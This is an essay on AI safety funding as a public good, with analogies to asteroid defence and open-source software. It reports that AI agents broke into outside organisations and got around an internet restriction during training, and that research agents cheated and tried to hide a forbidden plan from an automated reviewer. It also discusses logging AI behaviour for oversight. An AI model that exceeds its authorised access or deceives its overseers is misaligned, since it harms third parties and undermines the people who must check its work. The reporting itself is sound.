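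The value of this money also depends on how well AI companies are doing. A serious accident, or a law that forced companies to stop training new models, would probably lower their share prices. Donors would then have less to give when safety work mattered most, and those who wanted strict rules would be arguing for something that shrank their own donations.

### When a large donor disappears

Most evidence on whether donors wait for one another is indirect, because we rarely see how other donors respond when one stops giving. But two large funders have left fields like this one in recent years. In the earlier example of two donors who each give until the shared pot equals the money they have left, when one donor leaves, the other replaces exactly half of the lost money. So if the remaining donors in a field have been free riding, they should replace part of the lost money, whereas if they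 never valued the work, their giving should not change.

The FTX Future Fund was the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It started in February 2022 and had given about $32 million to AI safety by August, a rate of more than $60 million a year. By comparison, Open Philanthropy gave the field $46 million in 2023. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. Promised grants went unpaid, and many organisations that had received money after 11 August had to return it.

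Total funding for AI safety recovered quickly after FTX collapsed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, more than half of all it had given to the cause since 2019. Five months after the bankruptcy, the British government gave its AI taskforce £100 million, about four times what the Future Fund had given to AI safety in its lifetime. But the government was responding to ChatGPT, which was released in the month FTX collapsed, and it would probably have spent the money even if FTX had survived.

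The recovery in total funding also did little for the organisations that had lost a grant. Redwood Research received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and $6.6 million from the Future Fund in July of that year. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.3 million. Grants are irregular, so one year of lower funding is weak evidence, but Redwood's main donor did not immediately fill the gap. Redwood did not receive a larger grant until November 2025, when it got $36 million.

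The second case is easier to interpret because ChatGPT played no part in it. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, was for years the largest private funder of work on nuclear security, and in some years supplied about half of all foundation money for it. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field by the end of 2023 and offered its grantees roughly $30 million in final grants to soften the exit. Private funding for the field fell from around $50 million a year to nearer $30 million after MacArthur left. A few new sources opened, including a nuclear fund at Longview Philanthropy, but they replaced only a small part of the loss.

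Grantees had more than two years' warning, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 put nuclear war back on front pages, so other donors knew about both the danger and the funding gap. The two-donor example predicts that they would fill half the gap. They filled less, which suggests that most rich people were not waiting to give once another donor stopped. Some may have doubted that private money could achieve much in a field where governments own the weapons. MacArthur left after an outside evaluation found no clear route to its main goal, which is unlikely to have encouraged others to take its place.

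Neither case is a clean experiment, but together they suggest that governments or existing donors replace a lost donor's money when they already have reasons to spend more, and that a field may shrink when they don't. Shrinking is worse for the beneficiaries than ordinary free riding, in which someone else eventually pays.

### What few donors do to a field

Relying on one donor is risky even when the donor stays. Animal welfare groups also learned about the risks of relying on one donor from FTX. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who heads one of these groups, told KSL that people in effective altruism now try not to rely too heavily on any single funder. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and many of AI safety's first funders belonged to it.

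That common background is also open to criticism. The donors, the people who run the organisations and many employees of Anthropic share friends, training and assumptions about which dangers matter. If those assumptions are wrong, nobody in the group is well placed to notice. A company that made such a mistake would lose business, and voters can remove a government, but a foundation can continue making the mistake until its money runs out.

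Coefficient Giving largely concedes the first point. In October 2025 it published an appeal, quoted by Transformer, for more funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". In a public discussion in late July 2026, reported by KSL, Berger said he did not expect the foundation to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Many of the new donors will be Anthropic employees who have little time and much the same outlook, and Coefficient Giving now offers funds through which they can give. If they use these funds, the new donors will add little diversity of opinion.

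Berger defends philanthropy more directly on the question of accountability. He told Smith that donors should fund work that has a strong ethical case but no market or majority support. AI safety fit that description ten years ago, when most people thought it strange. His best evidence is from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyse what had happened. Berger says such expertise would not exist without donations. Government institutes could in principle supply it, but he says they have struggled to keep staff. His argument explains why somebody outside government had to start the work, but it is less convincing as a reason for a handful of people to keep choosing its direction now that governments are interested.

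The most awkward problem is money from the companies under scrutiny. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommended that independent bodies review developers' claims, and required that such reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, said that the company's employees could become a major source of donations to the non-profits best placed to review those claims. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you to account always carries risks.

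Donors' financial interests can affect which AI safety groups grow, even if no donor threatens anyone. An employee whose savings are in Anthropic shares may sincerely prefer research that makes AI models safer to a campaign that would stop the company from building them. If thousands of employees share that preference, only groups whose work fits the company's plans will grow. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests.

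Berger responds to this kind of charge by saying that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less personal stake in the rivalry between AI companies than others do. But the two organizations have close links: Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. According to a spokesperson quoted by KSL, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The transfer removes the motive of private gain, but if the non-profit still holds the shares, their charitable budget rises and falls with Anthropic's value.

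A foundation can also decline to fund PauseAI because it thinks a halt is a bad idea or unachievable, and outsiders can't tell this motive from a financial one. Grant records might help distinguish the two over time. If donors' financial interests are shaping the field, groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than groups whose tests are used in voluntary company policies, even when independent reviewers rate their work equally highly.

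Some recipients refuse industry money to protect their independence. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, takes nothing from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and it has turned donations down. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from AI companies' employees when Transformer checked in March 2026. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, and its publisher refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. An organisation that refuses industry money depends more on the few large donors outside the industry, at least until governments pay for more of this work.

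## What AI companies do about safety when they pay for it themselves

AI companies have far more money, staff and computing power than the donors and institutes that work on safety, so what they fund matters more than most grants. If the theory is right, they would be expected to pay for safety work that improves their products, reassures customers or satisfies regulators, and neglect work that mostly protects strangers. Two ways to check this are to look at the research they publish and at whether they kept promises that became expensive.

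### What the companies publish

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into 11 kinds of research. For each kind, they asked whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it with regulators or make its products more useful.

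| Kind of research | Papers | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 31 | Much more helpful chatbots |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect benefits, such as easier hiring |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Customers with high-stakes uses |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 | Evidence to show regulators and the public |
| Honesty | 3 | More trustworthy products |
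| Power-seeking by AI | 3 | Little, and the product may become less useful |
| New, inherently safer designs | 2 | Nothing soon |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Fewer leaks of personal data |
| Building small deceptive models to study | 1 | Nothing soon, with some legal risk |
| Dangers from AI systems interacting | 0 | Some, but blame for failures is unclear |
| Controlling AI that may be disloyal | 0 | Little |

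The first four rows account for 69 of the 80 papers, and companies have an obvious reason to pay for the work in three of those rows. Training on human feedback, for example, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer, began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. A company that builds a deceptive model to study it gets much less in return. If the company's product later deceives someone, a court may also find the company negligent because it knew about the danger.

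Interpretability fits the theory badly because it does little for customers in the short run. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may be the reason. Honesty doesn't fit either, because it would be valuable in a product but only three papers are about it. The right-hand column is also a matter of judgement, and one can usually think of a commercial reason for something a company has already done.

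Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would do more work on controlling disloyal AI if outsiders showed that it was promising. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It includes a plan to log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. Redwood Research, which is funded largely by donations, did much of the early work on control. Donors may therefore do the most good by funding the first, unprofitable stage of ideas that companies will later adopt.

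Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied more papers and a wider range of harms. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify the 1,178 that dealt with safety or reliability. They divided credit for joint papers, so OpenAI got half a paper if half the authors worked there. They also searched all the titles and abstracts for words related to eight areas where they thought AI products posed high risks.

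| Area | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Flattery, persuasion and addiction | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
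| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns give each count as a share of the total, which is 1,527 papers for companies and 3,578 for universities. Companies write about accuracy twice as often as universities do, which makes sense because customers notice errors. They write about medicine and misinformation less than half as often. None of the papers dealt with addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, although the chatbot company Character.ai was already facing lawsuits alleging that its products had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

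But universities, which have no product to protect, do only slightly better. These eight areas make up 6 per cent of their papers and 4 per cent of the companies'. Part of the reason may be that only the companies have detailed records of how people use their products. Companies also devote a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16 per cent against 12. The counts for single areas are small and depend on keywords, and only 18 per cent of the papers that mentioned finance were about safety.

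Strauss and colleagues attribute these gaps to commercial incentives and to a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think draws companies towards speculative dangers and away from present ones. If they are right about the preoccupation, the companies' researchers are doing some work to prevent catastrophe because they believe it matters. Publication counts can't show whether this is true, because alignment research, one of the largest categories the companies publish in, also improves products.

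Both studies miss unpublished work. A company may leave a defence unpublished to keep attackers from studying it or rivals from copying it, or because nobody wants to write the paper. Delaney and colleagues think this is especially likely for robustness. Companies may therefore have done work even where the table has an empty row. Strauss and colleagues see some evidence that the companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, possibly for competitive reasons.

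### Safeguards that companies already pay for

The companies spend some money on protecting people who aren't their customers. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on safeguards it calls ASL-3, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Most victims of such a weapon would have no connection with Anthropic, and the filters can get in the way of legitimate scientists, some of whom need exemptions. According to the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several other companies also added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated plans that year for managing the most serious risks.

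Companies do this partly because customers and regulators push them to. A bank won't buy an AI agent that strangers can hijack, and a hospital won't buy one that invents diagnoses. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers of the most powerful models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. But most of the companies' measures were still voluntary when Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote, and several companies had acted before any law required them to.

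In a post explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) credits its own example for OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting similar frameworks within months of its first policy in September 2023. That may be true, but Anthropic is not a neutral judge. It also says in the post that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards on its own "at reasonable costs". A company may adopt a cheap safeguard even if most of the benefit goes to outsiders, as in the earlier example of the $2 million safety method, so expensive safeguards are a better test of whether companies will pay to protect others.

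### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AI companies are short of computing power more often than anything else, and the team's work was unlikely to produce anything OpenAI could sell soon. If OpenAI had kept this promise, that would have been strong evidence that a company will pay for a public good.

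Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. The company reviewed its allocation of computing power every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra capacity between reviews. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

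Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, publicly supported their account after resigning, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Most of the sources said the problem had worsened after Sutskever's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, though one said it had existed from the start. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. This was a defensible research strategy, but it also moved effort towards work that OpenAI had to do to release products.

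The promise was vague enough that OpenAI could have kept it without giving up much computing power. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total tripled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would be less than 7 per cent of the total a year later and less than 1 per cent after three years.

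Nobody outside OpenAI could check the promise or penalise the company for breaking it. Employees could penalise it only by leaving, and several did. Fortune (2024) listed eight further departures that August, including another co-founder, John Schulman. When skilled researchers are scarce, the threat of resignation gives them some power over what a company spends on safety. But the people who care most about safety are the ones who leave, so the company has fewer people to argue for it.

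### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became dangerously capable, and to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe. The pledge didn't depend on what rivals did. Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to doing alone.

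The policy describes the change as "driven by a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

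Anthropic's post adds some reasons that have less to do with rivals. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but those results didn't prove that the models were dangerous, and slower laboratory trials took so long that newer models had arrived by the time they finished. Governments had also turned their attention to competitiveness. Some safeguards may also be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND judged that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible", and would probably need help from national security agencies.

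Whether a lone pause would make the world less safe depends on how rivals respond. Suppose one careful developer has a 0.5 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster and each of nine rivals has a 1 per cent chance. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 9.1 per cent. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, it falls to 8.6 per cent. But the rivals might become more dangerous, because they lose its safety research or take over its customers and grow faster. If each rival's risk rises to about 1.06 per cent, the benefit of the pause is cancelled. Anthropic's argument could well be right, but every developer that considers itself more careful than average can use the same argument, and nobody will pause if they all do.

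Critics were more concerned about trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. A pledge to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge before that point. It writes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Anthropic says it considered keeping the pledge and defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. Openly dropping a promise is better than pretending to keep it, but it still leaves outsiders with fewer commitments they can rely on.

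The new policy did keep some obligations. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, describes the institute's initial reaction to the update as "rather negative", but notes that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic also agreed to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and to match competitors' safeguards when these are more effective and cost about the same. In an appendix, Anthropic commits to following the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. This resembles the conditional pledge in which each company pays only if the others do. No company has to pay alone under such a pledge, but it has no effect until several companies make similar pledges and can check on one another. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an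 appendix on competitors.

### A small shared fund

In 2023, four leading AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded the Frontier Model Forum, through which they could fund safety work jointly. That October, the Forum announced an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers, with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists, including Jaan Tallinn. This was less than a quarter of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety that year, and about a fifth of the cost of the $50 million project in the example of the ten companies.

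Free riding would explain why the fund is so small, but so would a preference for spending the money internally. A company that hires its own safety researchers chooses what they work on, sees the results first and can keep them secret. Joint research can also raise competition-law problems, though Delaney and colleagues point out that the law often allows companies to cooperate when doing so benefits the public. The fund shows that the companies can agree to pay for shared research, but so far they have only contributed amounts that cost them almost nothing.

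### The pauses of 2026

The companies' conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026 is harder to explain as a simple race. On 18 August OpenAI said it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August the company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

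In September, one of OpenAI's agents got around a restriction on internet access during training, and the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Reuters then reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

The costs that companies would bear themselves explain much of this. An AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and frightens business customers, and one that ignores its instructions is a defective product. The pauses came after incidents that had already embarrassed the companies or soon would have. The pauses also cost fairly little, because both companies went on selling the models they had already released, and OpenAI began to release its next one,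 GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

Public pressure probably mattered too. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack a month before OpenAI announced its first pause, and American regulators and at least one senator were investigating by September. This pressure may explain why the companies announced their pauses instead of pausing quietly. It explains the cancelled release less well, because the problem had appeared in internal tests and OpenAI could have launched the model with a warning. The cancellation is the best evidence here that a company will sometimes give up a lead for safety, though a buggy launch would also have hurt the company.

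On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down. These statements alone aren't evidence of altruism, because in the race models even a purely selfish company would welcome a limit that bound all its rivals equally. The company in front would welcome it most, since a slower race helps it stay there. It is more telling that Anthropic committed itself to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone, and that Altman then pledged to do the same. People in the laboratory games behaved similarly, giving more when they saw others give. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed, and a limit on pace protects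 nobody if a capable company stays outside it.

Altruism may still play some part. Delaney and colleagues note that all three leading companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and Anthropic's record on interpretability suggests that founders' motives can influence budgets for years. But companies' promises have been a poor guide to what they do, in either direction. OpenAI promised computing power and didn't deliver it. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause in February, then paused some of its training anyway a few months later. In both cases, the cost at the time seems to have influenced the company more than its promise did.

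### When AI does the safety research

Safety research has so far depended on scarce and expensive people, who can leave a company and take their skills with them, though this may change. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who is on Fortune's list of departures from OpenAI, now works at Anthropic, where he helped run an experiment on replacing some of this labour with AI agents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave the agents ten known faults to correct in small AI models, including flattery, deception, invented facts, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

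Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the model on several standard tests. The agents could read one another's results and try again for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and a method was disqualified if it made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

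The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results.

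Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Researchers at the leading companies might also have had better ideas.

Even so, each agent cost about $4 an hour in fees for using the AI model, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour day. The $4 doesn't include the chips the agents need to train on. An agent running all year would cost about $35,000 in fees, compared with the $400,000 per person assumed in the earlier projection of how much money the field could absorb. If agents can do a large part of the work, donors could spend far more without waiting for new researchers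 to train.

On this evidence, cheap agents could let more groups do safety research. A university could afford to repeat the main experiment, because its small models are free to download, the training needs one chip, and Chen and colleagues have published their code.

Their other experiment supports the opposite conclusion. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the same ten faults in an early, unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the unfinished model's score on an automated audit to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released after full safety training. Outsiders can't repeat this experiment, because only Anthropic has the unfinished model. If the most important faults appear first in the newest systems, only the companies that own those systems will be able to study those faults early.

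Larger experiments would favour the companies further. Chen and colleagues expect that some faults will appear only when AI agents work for days at a time, and finding these would take many long and expensive runs. Safety research would then depend mainly on computing power, and its scale would depend on decisions like those OpenAI's executives made about the Superalignment team. Human researchers who are refused computing power can resign and work elsewhere, but their resignations would matter less to a company that has automated the work.

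Automation may also widen the gap between safety work that companies want and safety work they don't. The agents improve whatever the tests measure, and most of the ten faults are ones that annoy customers or embarrass the developer. The study doesn't show that agents can make progress on problems that have no reliable test, such as finding information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. Agents could also mislead their supervisors more easily on such problems. Even with clear tests, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer.

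The agents relied heavily on published research. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods built on one known approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature survey, the agents achieved 21 per cent of the possible improvement, down from 29 per cent, though the researchers ran each version only once. If companies automate their safety research and stop publishing it, outside researchers will have less to build on, even if they can afford the same agents.

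Outsiders can still influence the work by designing the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best methods. A good public test of a neglected danger costs much less than the computing power needed to train a leading model, and every company's agents could work on it. But companies would have to choose to use it, and those that rent out the best agents could bar outsiders from using them for research that might embarrass the company.

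## Asteroids, open-source software and biological weapons: protection run by a few people

AI safety is too young to show what happens when a few people protect everyone for decades. Three older efforts have run long enough: the search for dangerous asteroids, the upkeep of software that nearly every computer relies on, and the office that supports the treaty against biological weapons. The asteroid search is a useful test, even though an asteroid isn't a technological catastrophe, because nobody profits from the danger and no company falls behind its rivals by guarding against it.

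### Asteroids: a few telescopes

An asteroid a kilometre or two across could ruin harvests around the world for years. The National Research Council's 2009 *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* puts the average gap between impacts of roughly that size at about a million years. If astronomers find the object decades before impact, engineers have time to push it off course. One good catalogue serves every country, so detection depends almost entirely on the single best effort.

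The University of Arizona set up Spacewatch, one of the first asteroid searches, in 1981, and it began finding asteroids routinely in 1984 with a 0.9-metre telescope. In 1992 a NASA workshop estimated that a nearly complete census of the large ones would take several centuries at the current pace, or about 25 years with a proper network of telescopes. In 1997 NASA was still spending only about $1 million a year on the search. The NASA scientist David Morrison used to say that on a typical night more people were working behind the counter of a local McDonald's than were looking for asteroids worldwide, though this was no longer true by the time Astronomy (2004) repeated it.

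Part of the early success was a by-product of military spending. From 1998 to 2004 a single programme, LINEAR, made more than half of all discoveries of near-Earth asteroids. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran it with money from the US Air Force and NASA, using technology developed to watch satellites.

In 1998 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of the objects at least a kilometre across within ten years. A House committee provided $1.6 million for the following year but dropped the item from later bills, so NASA took the money from other programmes. The surveys still came close to the target. In 2005 Congress asked for 90 per cent of objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, which required much better telescopes. Four years later the National Research Council found that the administration had not requested new money for this and Congress had not provided any. It also found that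 the United States was the only country with an active government search.

Other countries were therefore free riding, but that doesn't explain why the United States spent so little. Suppose an impact that comes once in a million years would kill one American in ten, or about 30 million people. That is an average of 30 deaths a year, worth about $300 million at the $10 million per life that Jones used for AI. Counting only American lives, a $4 million search would pay for itself if it led to preventing a little over 1 per cent of that harm. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, but the search would still be worth funding if the true figure were much lower.

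### Why the asteroid budget grew

NASA's planetary defense budget grew from 2010 onwards, for reasons that had little to do with new evidence of danger. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) traces the rise year by year. The last row of the table comes from NASA's auditors.

| Budget year | Spending on asteroid search and defence | What NASA was planning |
|---|---|---|
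| 2009 | $3.7 million | Four years into the second mandate, no new telescope |
| 2012 | $20.4 million | Sending astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2014 | $40.5 million | Moving a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit |
| 2019 | $157 million | DART, a spacecraft that would crash into an asteroid to change its path |
| 2023 | $135.5 million | NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding asteroids |

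The first two jumps came when NASA's human spaceflight programme needed asteroids to visit. The third owed much to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which was about to run out of planetary missions to build. Congress started paying for the DART mission before NASA had formally asked for it. In September 2022 the spacecraft hit its target and changed the asteroid's orbit.

In February 2013 an 18-metre object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. The search budget doubled the next year, but Dreier points out that the White House had settled on the increase before the explosion. He relies on timing and on the reasons NASA gave in its budget requests, so he can't rule out that officials also cared about the danger. His account does show that the danger alone had not been enough in the previous five years, when the arguments were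 the same.

### B612 and its missing telescope

The B612 Foundation, a Californian non-profit led by the former astronaut Ed Lu, tried to use donations to pay for Sentinel, a space telescope that would search for asteroids. According to Scientific American, NASA agreed in 2012 to provide help worth about $30 million if B612 met a series of deadlines. Sentinel would cost an estimated $450 million, and the foundation needed $30 million to $40 million a year to keep it on schedule. SpaceNews found from a tax filing that B612 had less than $1 million in assets at the end of 2013. NASA ended the agreement in 2015. Motherboard's *NASA has cut off the group that wants to save us* reports that by then the planned launch had slipped from 2016 to 2019 and B612 had not begun developing the spacecraft. The foundation later gave up on Sentinel and turned to software that finds asteroids in existing images.

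Behind the Black's blog post *NASA pulls funding from private asteroid hunter* blames B612 for never explaining how investors could make money. Asteroid protection is a public good, so B612 couldn't charge the people it protected. The project was even harder to fund because an unfinished telescope finds no asteroids. Early donors risked paying for a project that never reached its fundraising target. Conditional pledges, refunded if B612 fell short, would have removed that risk. NASA was also considering a similar telescope, NEOCam, and donors who expected taxpayers to pay for one had little reason to pay for another.

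NASA's telescope also had a slow start, repeatedly losing to missions with more scientific appeal until the agency gave planetary defence its own budget line. Even then, NASA gave the project, by now called NEO Surveyor, $90 million in 2023, though it had projected that $174.2 million would be needed. *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General, blames such shortfalls for raising the cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delaying the launch from 2026 to 2028.

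The audit also gives reason to doubt that voters' lack of interest is the main obstacle. Six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that watching for asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. Within NASA, though, planetary defence competes for money with science missions, which many scientists have thought more valuable. NASA's policy office drafted a study of these problems in 2023 but never released it, because it expected senior managers to object.

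In May 2025 the office in charge of planetary defence had one full-time civil servant, the same number as its predecessor in 2014. Including part-time staff, it had the equivalent of about three full-time people. The office also pays for work at observatories, universities and NASA centres, so the whole effort is larger than its staff numbers suggest. By April 2025 astronomers had found about 45 per cent of the estimated objects 140 metres or larger, up from 24 per cent in 2014. That was still only half as many as Congress had wanted them to find by 2020.

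NASA (2026) reported in October that NEO Surveyor's sunshade, its largest component, was ready. After launch, the telescope should take 10 to 12 years to reach the 90 per cent target. But NASA's projections showed planetary defence funding falling sharply after 2027, with no new asteroid mission to follow. The White House has also tried two years in a row to cancel a spacecraft already on its way to Apophis, an asteroid that will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029. *Trump's NASA cuts would leave U of A asteroid mission dead* reports that Congress restored part of the money the first time, after lobbying by the university that leads the mission.

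### Open-source software: the unpaid maintainer

Anyone may read, copy and change open-source software, so it is a public good by both tests. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024, quoted in Willison, 2024) puts the supply-side value of widely used open-source software at $4.15 billion, which is the cost of writing it all again from scratch. It puts the demand-side value at $8.8 trillion, which is what companies would pay if each had to write its own version of everything it uses. The demand-side value is more than 2,000 times the supply-side value because so many companies use the same code.

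The $8.8 trillion figure overstates what the world would lose if free software vanished, because most companies would buy a shared substitute from a supplier instead of each writing their own. The Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* gives the study's range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, but every figure in that range is based on companies writing their own. The safer conclusion is that the software costs very little compared with how much it is used.

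Hoffmann and his colleagues also found that 5 per cent of the developers created 96 per cent of the demand-side value. heise online's *Harvard study* puts this group at about 3,000 people worldwide and reports the researchers' warning that companies contribute too little. The concentration isn't in itself a sign of neglect, because a few popular programs account for most use and it would be wasteful for thousands of people to write rival versions of each. It becomes dangerous when nobody pays these developers to keep their software secure.

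OpenSSL, the best-known example, encrypts the connection between a web browser and a website. In early 2014 most of the world's web servers relied on it, but only one person worked on it full time, helped by a handful of volunteers. Donations came to about $2,000 a year, and the rest of the project's money came from consulting, which took time away from checking the code.

In April 2014 researchers announced a flaw in OpenSSL that they named Heartbleed. The program let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and asking for the same message back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length of the message, so an attacker could send one character, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive thousands of characters from the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. A volunteer had made the mistake at the end of 2011, the colleague who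 reviewed his work had missed it, and the flawed code had been in use for two years. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, wrote that the mystery was why this hadn't happened more often.

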